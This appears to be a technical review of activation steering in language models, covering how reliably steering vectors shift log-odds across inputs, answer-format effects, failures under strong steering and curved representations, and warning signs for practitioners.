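The shift is easy to measure with multiple-choice questions. Suppose answer A shows the target behaviour and answer B doesn't. For each question, researchers record the log-odds of A against B, which is the difference between their logits, at several steering strengths and fit a straight line. The slope is the number of nats the vector adds to the log-odds per unit of strength. Under the additive rule, the lines can have different intercepts but all have the same slope.

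Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of this kind in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used 40 datasets, each about one behaviour, such as a persona, a political view or a wish to avoid being shut down. They built a difference-of-means vector from 40% of each dataset, chose the layer with another 10% and tested on the rest. They ran each test question at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to +1.5, in both Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

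In every dataset, the slopes of the lines varied widely and some were negative, meaning that the vector made the target answer less likely for those questions. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. The slopes for accepting a neutral change of goals formed one broad cluster, while those for preferring immediate rewards formed two. This variation is not sampling noise, because the logits come straight from the model.

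Many of the lines also fitted badly. Tan and colleagues report that the root-mean-square error of the fit was often larger than the slope. For the seven strengths they used, a line with a positive slope smaller than this error explains less than half of the variation in that question's log-odds. They still regard the slope as a reasonable first approximation.

Average slopes were much more stable. A dataset's average slope in one model predicted its average slope in another, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.93 among four models, including Llama 3.1 70B. How far a behaviour can be steered on average seems to depend more on the behaviour and its questions than on the model.

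### The effect of the answer format

Part of the spread comes from the format of the answers. In the persona datasets, the in-character answer can be "Yes" or "No", and either can be labeled A or B. Tan and colleagues balanced these combinations when they built the vectors, but the slopes still depended on them. The vector for accepting neutral goal changes worked better when the target answer was B, and the vector for a model's awareness of being a language model worked better when it was A. Steering generally worked better when the target answer was "Yes" than when it was "No", though not in every dataset. The format explained much of the variance in slopes in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

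This differs from a model's fixed preference for one letter, which would raise or lower a question's whole line without changing its slope. Correcting the output for that preference therefore leaves the slopes unchanged.

*Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) measures the effect of answer format more directly. It steers models' judgments of whether something is correct, using a direction fitted to Yes/No verdicts. One unit of steering strength moved the log-odds by 2.39 nats when the models answered "Yes" or "No", by 1.30 when they answered with the letters A and B, and by 0.46 when the letters were swapped. Random directions had almost no effect. If the effects of an answer's meaning and its letter are additive, the meaning contributes 0.88 nats in the lettered versions, and the letter adds or subtracts 0.42 depending on the order.

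A larger letter effect would reverse the slope for some questions. If the meaning contributed 0.5 nats and the letter 1 nat, half of the questions would have a slope of 1.5 and the other half a slope of −0.5. The slopes would form two clusters and 50% of the questions would shift the wrong way, even though every part of the effect is additive.

### How averages hide the spread

Suppose each question starts at even odds and each unit of steering strength adds an average of 2 nats to the log-odds of the target answer, with a standard deviation of 2 nats across questions. If these per-unit shifts are normally distributed, 16% of them are negative. The table compares the average probability of the target answer with the probability under a uniform shift.

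| Strength | Every question shifts by 2 nats per unit | Slopes average 2 nats, standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 70% |
| 1 | 88% | 78% |
| 2 | 98% | 82% |

At strength 1, the average probability is 78%, not 88%. Converting 78% back into log-odds would suggest that the vector adds about 1.2 nats, although the true average is 2. As the strength grows, the average probability levels off at 84%, the share of questions with positive slopes.

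Both columns still follow smooth S-shaped curves. If we add the mirror-image values for negative strengths, the two columns correlate at 0.996. We would therefore expect a high correlation between predicted and observed averages, like the 0.98 that Bigelow and colleagues report for their persona experiments, whether or not the shift is uniform. Their statements are also balanced between "Yes" and "No", so a bias towards either word largely cancels in the average. Narcissism, one of the five personas in those experiments, is among the ten least steerable datasets in both main models that Tan and colleagues tested.

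The invented standard deviation of 2 nats is not extreme. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built vectors for 36 of the same datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat, using seven ways of writing the training prompts. On the six most steerable datasets, the average shift at strength 1 was 2.12 to 3.15 nats, depending on the prompt type, and 9.5% to 22.5% of questions moved the wrong way. If the prompt type with the largest average shift had the smallest wrong-way share, the one with the smallest shift had the largest share, and the shifts are roughly normal, their standard deviation is between 2.4 and 2.8 nats. Over all 36 datasets, the wrong-way share was 29% to 43%, depending on the prompt type. For single datasets it ranged from 3% to 50%.

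### Geometric signs of a reliable vector

Braun looked for features of the training activations that predict which steering vectors work. Each training pair gives one difference vector, and each steering vector is the average of 250 of them.

One predictor is directional agreement, the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector. Datasets with higher agreement had larger average shifts and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. Differences that disagree cancel when averaged, so the steering vector is shorter than a typical difference. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, these ratios would correspond to average cosines of about 0.5 and less than 0.25.

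The other predictor is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering direction, measured as the number of standard deviations between their averages. In steerable datasets the groups formed two distinct humps, and in the others they overlapped. The spread of the difference vectors' lengths, relative to their average length, was similar in all the datasets. Braun concludes that inconsistent direction, not inconsistent length, makes steering unreliable.

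In the Gaussian case from earlier, the vector adds $D^2$ nats for every activation, however much the groups overlap, so separation should predict the size of the shift but not which questions move the wrong way. Something outside that model has to make the shift vary between questions. When it does vary, a smaller average shift means more questions move the wrong way. With a standard deviation of 2 nats, 11% do when the average is 2.5 nats, and 31% when it is 1 nat. Separation may therefore predict reliability mainly because it predicts the average shift.

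*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) extended the analysis to six newer models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. The best predictor of a dataset's average slope was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups. The correlation was 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. If activations vary equally in all directions, this ratio is proportional to $D^2$, so the additive account predicts such a correlation. But because the slopes are averages, the result doesn't show that the shift is the same for every input when the ratio is high.

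The accuracy of a trained probe is a poorer guide to where steering works. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), a probe classified five kinds of factual prompt with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, yet adding vectors at the early layers did nothing. Each activation has thousands of entries, so a classifier can find a plane that separates almost any two small groups. Billa had more success with the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to a middle layer's activation and reads off the top word. Across 24 two-valued concepts, such as Europe against Asia, the lens's best accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the steering effect in five models. Excluding the concepts that the lens could hardly read lowered the correlation to about 0.5 in two of the models.

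### Why the shift varies

The vector may contain features other than the target concept, such as the answer letter. If so, an input's shift is the sum of the intended effect and the effects of those other features. Slopes should then form clusters, and splitting the questions by the unwanted feature should explain the spread. The answer-format results fit this well, but simple contamination can't fully explain them, because balancing the letters should have removed them from the average. The slopes still depended on the letter, which suggests that the later layers respond differently to the same vector in different formats.

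Another result from Braun also suggests that the vector affects which questions fail. The seven prompt types produced vectors with cos similarities to one another as low as 0.07. Their average effects were similar across datasets, with many correlations above 0.8, but the questions that moved most often differed from vector to vector, and some correlations across questions were negative. If certain questions were just hard to steer, the same ones should have failed with every vector. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that vectors with very different directions can change behaviour equally, so a good average effect doesn't show that a vector has isolated one concept.

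Cleaning the training data might then help, but the evidence is limited. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found that some pairs of instructions gave directions that conflicted with the rest and diluted the vector. A pilot test selected only 6 of 60 model-concept combinations as likely to benefit from removing such pairs. For one concept, removing them improved steering in a smaller model but worsened it in Gemma 3 27B.

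Alternatively, the concept may not have a single direction. *WAQS* (2026) replaces the linear probe with a quadratic one, $f(h)=h^\top W h+w\cdot h+b$, where $W$ is a symmetric matrix. Adding a fixed vector then changes the reading by

$$f(h+m\,v)-f(h)=m\,v\cdot(w+2Wh)+m^2\,v^\top W v$$

The shift now depends on the activation $h$, so the same vector can raise the concept's log-odds on one prompt and lower them on another. No choice of training prompts would make the shift uniform. This fits Braun's finding that none of the seven prompt types clearly outperformed the others, and Braun favours this explanation. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* (Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) also reports a result that fits: many behaviours can't be steered at any layer or strength.

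Low directional agreement doesn't show that the shift varies by input, because differences scattered randomly around one true direction would also have low cosines. Bhattarai and Alhanai simulated this case with artificial activations and found that their signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked how well the steering vector recovered the true direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. They infer that real vectors fail when they miss the concept's direction. But their simulation assumes the concept has one direction, so it can't show whether a real vector fails because it misses that direction or because the concept has no single direction.

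On some inputs, the model may also have part of the vector's evidence already. If it discounts repeated evidence, its slopes would be smaller on questions where the target answer was already likely. Discounting can shrink a slope to zero but can't make it negative, so it doesn't explain the negative slopes on about a third of questions. Tan and colleagues come closest to testing for discounting. They added sentences to the prompt that state or deny the behaviour. A vector built with one version of the prompt tended to work less well on another version when the model's unsteered answers differed more between the two, but the rank correlations were only −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen. The correlations also don't separate prompts that made the behaviour more likely from prompts that made it less likely, which a test of discounting would need to do.

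In one failed case, steering towards "she" raised the word's probability by only 1.2 percentage points, which Billa similarly attributes to its high starting probability of about 40%. That can't account for so small a rise, because a given shift in log-odds changes a probability most when it is near 50%. The rise from 40% to 41.2% is a shift of only 0.05 nats.

The first two explanations therefore have more support than the third, and both may be true. Plotting each question's slope against its unsteered log-odds, its answer format and its position in activation space would help distinguish the explanations. If format accounted for nearly all the spread, the problem would be the multiple-choice test, and the additive rule could still hold for the concept itself.

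### Varying the strength by input

Many newer methods choose a different strength for each prompt or token, but they usually aim for a uniform end point rather than a uniform shift. *RAPTOR* (2026) uses a probe to calculate the strength that brings a concept's probability to a set target:

$$m=\frac{\operatorname{logit}p^*-\ell}{w\cdot v}$$

where $\ell$ is the probe's log-odds before steering and $p^*$ is the target, in this case 99.99%, or 9.2 nats. A prompt that starts at −3 nats then gets a shift of 12.2 nats, and one that starts at +3 gets 6.2. The shifts differ on purpose, and both prompts end with the same probability. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) is less drastic. It weakens the steering when the activation already agrees with the target, and reduces it or switches it off for prompts unlike the training data.

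*Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) multiplies selected entries of the activation instead of adding a constant to them. If an entry contributes 2 nats to the concept's log-odds on one prompt and −2 on another, multiplying it by 1.5 adds 1 nat on the first prompt and subtracts 1 on the second. Multiplying therefore changes the slope of the recalibration line, not its intercept.

Adjusting for the activation's length is the change most likely to make shifts more uniform. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) reports that probes in seven models read concepts almost as well after every activation was scaled to the same length, but could read almost nothing from length alone. So the information is in the angle between the activation and the concept's direction, and a fixed vector changes that angle less when the activation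 is longer. For example, adding a 5.8-unit vector in the concept's direction to a perpendicular activation raises the cosine between the activation and that direction from 0 to 0.5 if the activation is 10 units long, but only to 0.28 if it is 20 units long.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) removes this difference by setting the strength as a fraction of each activation's length. This scaling probably wouldn't remove much of the spread Tan and colleagues found. Aparin and Gaintseva report that lengths vary relatively little in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, though much more in Gemma. A difference in length also can't reverse the sign of a shift.

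Changing the direction as well as the strength could deal with reversed signs. *WAQS* recalculates the gradient of its quadratic probe for every token and steers along it. *IDEEA* (2026) sorts the training activations into clusters, matches each cluster without the concept to one with it, and can steer a new input in the direction for its nearest cluster. If the variation comes from curved or mixed representations, these methods should reduce it. Their published evaluations measure how well steering works but don't compare the log-odds shift across inputs.

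A more direct method would be to measure each input's slope with one extra run at a small strength, then divide the intended shift by that slope to get the strength to use. To add 2 nats, an input with a slope of 4 would need a strength of 0.5, and one with a slope of 1 would need a strength of 2. An input with a slope of −0.5 would need a strength of −4, which might shift the log-odds of the answer by the right amount but would push the activation a long way in the direction that is supposed to remove the concept.

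## Strong steering, curved representations and other failures of addition

Under the additive rule, a strong enough vector should make a model nearly certain of anything. If a persona starts with log-odds of −4 nats, or a probability of 2%, and each unit of strength adds 1 nat, strength 10 should raise its probability to 99.8%. But Bigelow and colleagues found that at large strengths the probability of an in-character answer returns to 50%. This happened even with very long prompts, whose examples made the unsteered model answer in character almost every time, so steering strongly toward the persona made the model less likely to show it.

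Because the test statements are balanced, a model would average 50% whether it was undecided about each statement or answered "Yes" to all of them. Either way, its answers no longer depend on whether a statement fits the persona.

### How rescaling limits the effect

Bigelow and colleagues suggest that very large strengths push activations outside the region where the concept's probability is meaningful. Ordinary text produces activations in only a small, curved part of activation space, called the activation manifold. Outside that region, a linear probe's reading may no longer match what the later layers do.

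Rescaling gives a more specific reason. As at the last layer, it reduces the prompt's weight as the vector grows, and in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models it happens before every attention and feedforward step. If a step reads a concept with weights $w$, its reading is therefore proportional to

$$\frac{w\cdot(h+m\,v)}{\lVert h+m\,v\rVert}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{w\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}\quad\text{as } m \text{ grows}$$

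The limit is finite, so the evidence can't grow without bound. The limit also doesn't depend on $h$, so the reading approaches the same value for every prompt. Suppose an activation is 10 units long and the steering vector is 5 units long and perpendicular to it.

| Strength | Length of the sum | Prompt's contribution after rescaling | What 3 nats of prompt evidence count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 100% | 3.0 nats |
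| 1 | 11.2 | 89% | 2.7 nats |
| 3 | 18.0 | 55% | 1.7 nats |
| 10 | 51.0 | 20% | 0.6 nats |

At a steering strength of 10, evidence in the prompt that should give a probability of 95% gives only 64%. This matters for the persona questions because the vector supplies the persona, but the statement the model has to judge is only in the prompt.

Later layers also lose influence. Each layer computes its increment from the rescaled activation, so the increment stays about the same size while the running total is now five times as long. A layer that would normally combine the persona with the statement therefore has only about a fifth of its usual effect on the next layer's input.

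### Concept against coherence

Text usually gets worse well before the answers reach chance. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measure the pull towards a concept and the loss of quality on the same log-odds scale. For each prompt they take two matching answers, such as a restaurant review that praises the food and one that criticises it. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the probabilities that the model gives these answers. Xu and colleagues treat each as the probability of a valid answer times the probability of that attitude, which gives

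$$\text{preference}=\ln\frac{P_+}{P_-},\qquad \text{utility}=\ln\frac{P_++P_-}{1-P_+-P_-}$$

Suppose the two valid answers have probabilities of 30% and 10% before steering, and 18% and 2% after it. Preference doubles from 1.10 to 2.20 nats, but utility falls from −0.41 to −1.39 nats because the answers' combined probability drops from 40% to 20%.

They measured both quantities in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using psychopathy questions, prompts about seeking power and ten concepts from a steering benchmark. At small strengths, preference changed roughly linearly, as the additive rule predicts. At larger strengths, the curve bent and then flattened. Utility was highest near strength zero, fell as the vector was added more strongly in either direction, and eventually levelled off.

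Changing the model's weights by increasing amounts produced curves of the same shape. A weight change alters each activation differently, so the flattening isn't specific to adding one constant vector.

To explain the curves, Xu and colleagues combine the vector's pull with a "validity" between 0 and 1, which declines as the activation leaves the manifold. A simple formula of this kind multiplies the two:

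$$\text{preference}(m)=(a\,m+b)\,D(m)$$

With $a=1$, $b=0$ and a validity of $D(m)=1/(1+m^2/9)$, preference is 0.9 nats at strength 1, peaks at 1.5 nats at strength 3 and falls to 0.8 nats at strength 10. If validity instead declined in proportion to $1/m$, preference would level off. So the same mechanism could produce either the flattening that Xu and colleagues found or the return to 50% in the persona experiments, depending on how quickly validity declines.

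Their formulas fit the measured curves closely, but that is weak evidence about the cause, since a smooth curve with several adjustable constants can fit many shapes. The utility measure also counts only two particular answers, so in open-ended writing, a steered model that wrote a third, equally good review would appear to have lost utility.

Xu and colleagues also train vectors with an objective called SPLIT, which rewards preference and penalises lost utility. They report that SPLIT strengthens the concept while preserving more utility than earlier objectives.

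### Invented facts and repetition

Braun and colleagues steered 13 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, while the models summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. The vectors targeted topic, sentiment, toxicity and reading level, at strengths from −5 to +5. Quality fell substantially in all the models above a strength of about 2 in either direction. At first the summaries included invented facts that suited the vector. At higher strengths they repeated words associated with it. Larger models stayed coherent at strengths that made the text of smaller ones incoherent.

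Treating steering as evidence explains the invented facts quite well. Suppose the log-odds that a patient recovered are −4 nats given the article, and a positive-sentiment vector adds 6 nats to the log-odds of every cheerful claim. The model then gives recovery a probability of 88% and may state in the summary that the patient recovered. Sentiment vectors also produced more invented facts than reading-level vectors did, as expected, since a simpler style makes no particular event more likely. The repetition is harder to explain this way, because no evidence about an article would make a string of repeated words a likely summary of it.

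Toxicity hardly rose until strength 2, while the quality of the summaries fell sharply above strength 1. Safety training may have given toxic text very low starting log-odds. A vector that adds 3 nats per unit of strength and leaves text coherent up to strength 2 can raise starting log-odds of −6 nats to even odds, but not log-odds of −12. Adding a vector may therefore fail to produce some concepts in coherent text, even if the additive rule holds throughout the coherent range.

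In the smallest Llama model, the average sentiment of news summaries, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from −0.08 without steering to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. The second unit of strength had about twice the effect of the first, although an S-shaped curve should already have started to flatten. These scores are classifier averages rather than probabilities, so they only weakly suggest that the second unit shifted the log-odds more than the first.

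### Angle and length

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. Aparin and Gaintseva separated these effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, steering for truthfulness, sentiment and low toxicity. They rotated each activation until its cosine with the steering vector reached a target, and set its length independently.

When an activation starts perpendicular to the steering vector, adding enough of the vector to bring the cosine between the sum and the vector to $\gamma$ makes the activation $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ times as long. For a cosine of 0.7, the added vector must be almost as long as the original activation, and the sum is 1.4 times as long as the original.

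When Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to a cosine of 0.7 but kept their original length, the models became much worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text. Making the rotated activations 1.2 times as long reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, which means the average log loss fell by about 0.6 nats per token. Scores on the steering tasks varied by only about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths they tried.

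They suggest that a longer activation has more room for information other than the concept. This is doubtful because rescaling gives the next step exactly the same numbers whether the activation is 1 or 1.2 times its original length. The length matters only when later layers add their increments, which change a longer activation less. Perhaps those layers respond badly to the unusual direction, and the extra length reduces the effect of their response.

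With a fixed steering vector, however, restoring the activation's original length after the addition made very little difference. The first token of the text may explain the contrast. In Llama and Qwen models, its activation has an unusual length, and other tokens attend to it heavily. If that activation is very long, adding a fixed vector barely changes its direction, but a rule that sets the cosine turns it as far as it turns other activations.

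### Beliefs about a list of numbers

Curvature can cause problems even at moderate steering strengths. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied this using beliefs whose correct values are known. They gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999, drawn from a normal distribution. The model has a separate token for each of these numbers, so its next-token probabilities directly show the distribution it expects. After about 100 numbers, those probabilities closely matched the true distribution.

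Sarfati and colleagues then collected activations for means from 300 to 700, keeping the standard deviation at 100, and found that the activations lay along a curve. Linear probes could tell the means apart with 87% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer, but a probe trained on two neighbouring means worked only for nearby means. The researchers found similar curved surfaces in other Llama models and in the LFM and OLMo families.

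In one experiment, researchers tried to steer a model from a distribution with a mean of 300 to one with a mean of 500. They subtracted the average last-layer activation for 300 from the average for 700 and added half the difference. The steered distribution could be centred on 500, but it was much too wide.

Log-linear pooling predicts otherwise. Write N(300, 100) for a normal distribution with a mean of 300 and a standard deviation of 100. Pooling N(300, 100) and N(700, 100) with equal weights gives

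$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-300)^2+(x-700)^2}{4\cdot 100^2}\right)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-500)^2}{2\cdot 100^2}\right)$$

This is exactly N(500, 100). An equal mixture of the two original distributions would also be centred on 500, but it would have two peaks and a standard deviation of 224. The log of the ratio between the two distributions is $(x-500)/25$, which is linear in $x$, so adding a multiple of it to a normal distribution's log-probabilities moves the mean without changing the width. The widening therefore counts against the simple reading that the model's belief is normal and the vector moves only its mean.

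### Why the steered distribution might be too wide

Sarfati and colleagues attribute the widening to the curve, since a straight line between two points on a curve leaves the curve. But at the last layer, adding a vector pools the model's actual output distributions exactly, apart from the final rescaling. The error must therefore come from the rescaling or from output distributions that aren't quite normal. What follows is a calculation, not something they measured.

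The final rescaling should make the distribution narrower. If the two average activations have the same length and are at right angles, the vector halfway between them is 0.71 times as long. Rescaling restores the original length, which multiplies every logit by 1.41 and reduces the standard deviation from 100 to 84.

Inexact tails are a better candidate. Pooling multiplies probabilities, so the pooled probability of 300 depends on the probability of 300 under the other distribution, which is centred on 700. If that distribution is exactly normal, this probability is about one in a million. Suppose the model instead spreads a small share of its probability evenly over all 1,000 numbers.

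| Share spread evenly | Standard deviation of the equal-weight pool |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 0.1% | about 145 |
| 1% | about 195 |

A 1% share raises the model's average log loss by at most 0.01 nats, so its ordinary predictions would still look almost perfect. Steering could therefore have followed the pooling formula exactly and still produced a distribution nearly twice as wide as intended.

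The curve itself may also arise because the tails of the model's distributions aren't exactly normal. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the log-probability of $x$ is $-x^2/2\sigma^2+\mu x/\sigma^2$ plus a term that doesn't depend on $x$. With $\sigma$ fixed, the part that depends on $x$ is linear in $\mu$. If the model's distributions were exactly normal, its rescaled last-layer activations would therefore lie on a straight line, apart from changes that don't affect the relative probabilities of the numbers.

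Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether changes in mean and width combine by addition. Starting from N(500, 100), they added the activation shift for a new mean to the shift for a new width, but the sum did not match the true activations for both changes together. Exact addition of log-probabilities would also fail this test. Moving the mean from 500 to 600 at a standard deviation of 100 takes evidence of 0.01 nats per unit of $x$. The same evidence moves the mean of N(500, 50) only to 525, because a narrower distribution needs more evidence to shift its mean by the same amount.

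In another experiment, the numbers switched from N(300, 100) to N(700, 100) after the first 1,000. The model's mean moved quickly to 700, while its distribution first widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. A Bayesian who assumed that all the numbers came from one distribution would expect a mean of only 392 after 300 new numbers. So the model treats ordinary evidence as if the source could change, and its distribution temporarily widens on its own when the evidence conflicts.

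### Steering along the curve

To avoid the widening, Sarfati and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the intermediate means and steered along it. The steered output then stayed much closer to N(500, 100). Adding the difference between two probes' weights widened the distribution, as plain addition had, but a direction that changed gradually with the mean preserved the width for means between 300 and 500.

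In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to other ordered concepts. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for each answer. They then moved from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along a fitted curve. At each step they measured how far the model's output distribution was from those it gives without intervention.

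| Task | Distance, straight line | Distance, along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Along the curve, probability moved through the answers in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, but on the straight path it jumped between answers that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of the straight path, unrelated words were sometimes more probable than any single day or letter.

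Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would make the outputs change in the natural order, and the resulting path bent in much the same way as the fitted curve. In a small video model trained on a car in a valley, steering along the straight path blurred the car or left its position ambiguous, while steering along the curved path moved it smoothly up the hill.

Log-linear pooling predicts these jumps when the distributions have a sharp peak. Suppose one activation gives Monday 95%, Tuesday 2%, Wednesday 0.2%, Thursday 0.1% and an unrelated word 1%, and another gives the same probabilities with the order of the days reversed. Among these five words, equal pooling gives Monday and Thursday 37% each, the unrelated word 12%, and Tuesday and Wednesday 8% each. Pooling the normal distributions made the middle most likely because their log-probabilities fall faster and faster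 with distance from the peak, which lowers the pooled probability of both ends more than that of the middle.

Whether this is a failure depends on what the researcher wants. A researcher who wants the model to answer "Tuesday" needs to follow the curve. But a person with equally good evidence for Monday and for Thursday should divide their belief between those two days rather than conclude that the answer is Tuesday, and the straight path produces roughly that division.

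Steering along either path in these experiments replaces the prompt's activation with a chosen point. This discards the evidence from the prompt, as other rules that steer to a fixed target also do.

Fitting the curve also requires labelled examples of every intermediate value, and the order of the values must be known. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) avoid labelling individual prompts. They train a network to place activations that lead to similar outputs close together, then steer along the resulting shortest paths. This method reliably reached the target answer on all four tasks in the table. It followed natural outputs more closely than the earlier methods for days and months, but less closely for letters and ages, which have many more possible answers.

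Days and ages have an obvious order, but it's less clear which examples should lie between an ordinary assistant and a psychopathic one, or whether the model represents such a path at all. Sarfati and colleagues acknowledge that continuous scales are harder to identify in natural language than in numbers.

### One direction for four tasks

Hewitt's note *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports the results that are hardest to reconcile with the additive rule. Hewitt used gradient descent to search for vectors with unusual properties. One direction steered a model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, and each of four strengths selected only one task. In another experiment, two vectors each steered towards a different task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

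Hewitt uses these results to challenge the common assumptions that a longer vector means more of the same concept and that adding two vectors combines their concepts. Both fail here, as does the additive rule for a yes/no concept. That rule predicts that a vector that adds 5 nats at strength 1 will add 20 at strength 4, and that the concept won't disappear in between.

Log-linear pooling is harder to refute, because in principle it allows both results when the behaviours compete. Suppose a response can perform at most one of four tasks. The table below gives invented log-odds, in nats, for each task against an ordinary response.

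| Task | No steering | Change per unit | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 3 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | +8 | **4** | 12 | 20 | 28 |
| B | −16 | +16 | 0 | **16** | 32 | 48 |
| C | −36 | +24 | −12 | 12 | **36** | 60 |
| D | −64 | +32 | −32 | 0 | 32 | **64** |

Every row changes linearly, yet a different task is the most probable at each strength, with a probability of at least 96%. A starting value of −64 nats isn't absurd for a whole response, since over 200 tokens that is only about −0.3 nats per token.

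The sum of two vectors can behave in the same way. Suppose three competing tasks each start with log-odds of −5 nats. One vector changes these log-odds by +8, −8 and +4, and the other changes them by −8, +8 and +4. Alone, the first vector gives the first task a probability of 94% and the third task 2%. When the vectors are added, the changes to the first two tasks cancel and the third task gains 8 nats, which raises its probability to 95%.

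These examples show only that a purely additive system could produce the results, and Hewitt's vectors may work differently. Hewitt attributes the results to highly non-linear processing, which seems likely for at least some of the effect. A response can easily have negative sentiment while performing another task, and strengthening one of two compatible tasks shouldn't switch the other off. Researchers could test for additivity by choosing a few fixed responses for each task and recording their log-probabilities at many steering strengths. Under log-linear pooling at the level of whole responses, the difference between any two log-probabilities would change linearly with steering strength.

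### Are difference-of-means vectors safer?

Hewitt sees no good reason to call averages of real activations more natural than optimised vectors. The obvious objection is that activation space has thousands of dimensions, so an optimiser can find odd directions that nobody would get by averaging. Hewitt replies that averages in spaces with so many dimensions are odd too, and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better while preserving quality. Hewitt invites anyone who disagrees to define naturalness in a way that excludes the counterexamples, and accepts that such a definition may exist.

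One could call a vector natural if adding it to activations that ordinary text produces gives other activations that ordinary text produces. In the Gaussian case, a difference of means does this exactly at strength 1, while an optimised vector has no such guarantee. This is some reason to trust difference-of-means vectors more, but it covers very few of the ways people use them. Halfway to the target, the steered activation can leave the curve, as it did for the lists of numbers. Beyond strength 1, there may be no text that produces the steered activation. The sum of two vectors is natural only if some text has both properties and the model represents them additively.

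Even an average can be a poor starting point. If the activations for the days of the week lie on a circle, their average is at the centre, where there may be no activations.

Other work also casts doubt on whether a working vector isolates its concept. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* compared steering vectors from four methods with sparse autoencoder features for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B. The matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, though the autoencoders' features could be as much to blame as the vectors. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that vectors with quite different directions can have the same effect. If so, a vector's good behaviour at one strength is weak evidence of how it will behave at another.

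Hewitt's note doesn't show that ordinary difference-of-means vectors switch between tasks, and Hewitt allows that some directions may be truly linear. In direct measurements, including those by Bigelow and colleagues, averaged vectors have changed log-odds almost linearly with steering strength over a limited range. The case for using these vectors therefore rests on such measurements, which have to cover the strengths and combinations a practitioner intends to use.

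### Warning signs

Most of these failures leave traces that a practitioner can measure before relying on a vector.

| Failure | Assumption that breaks | Warning sign to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Answers return to chance | Each unit of strength adds the same number of nats | Log-odds flatten as strength rises, and answers no longer vary with the question |
| Invented facts and repetition | The vector changes only the target concept | Claims missing from the source, repeated word pairs, higher log loss on ordinary text |
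| Prompt evidence fades | The prompt keeps its full weight | The steered activation is much longer than the original and nearly parallel to the vector |
| Too wide a distribution, or jumps between answers | A point halfway along the line encodes an intermediate belief | Spread, skipped answers and the probability of unrelated words at intermediate strengths |
| One direction steers several tasks | A longer vector means more of the same concept | Scores for unrelated behaviours at every strength in use |
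| A sum steers an unrelated task | The effects of two vectors add up | The shift from the sum differs from the total of the separate shifts |
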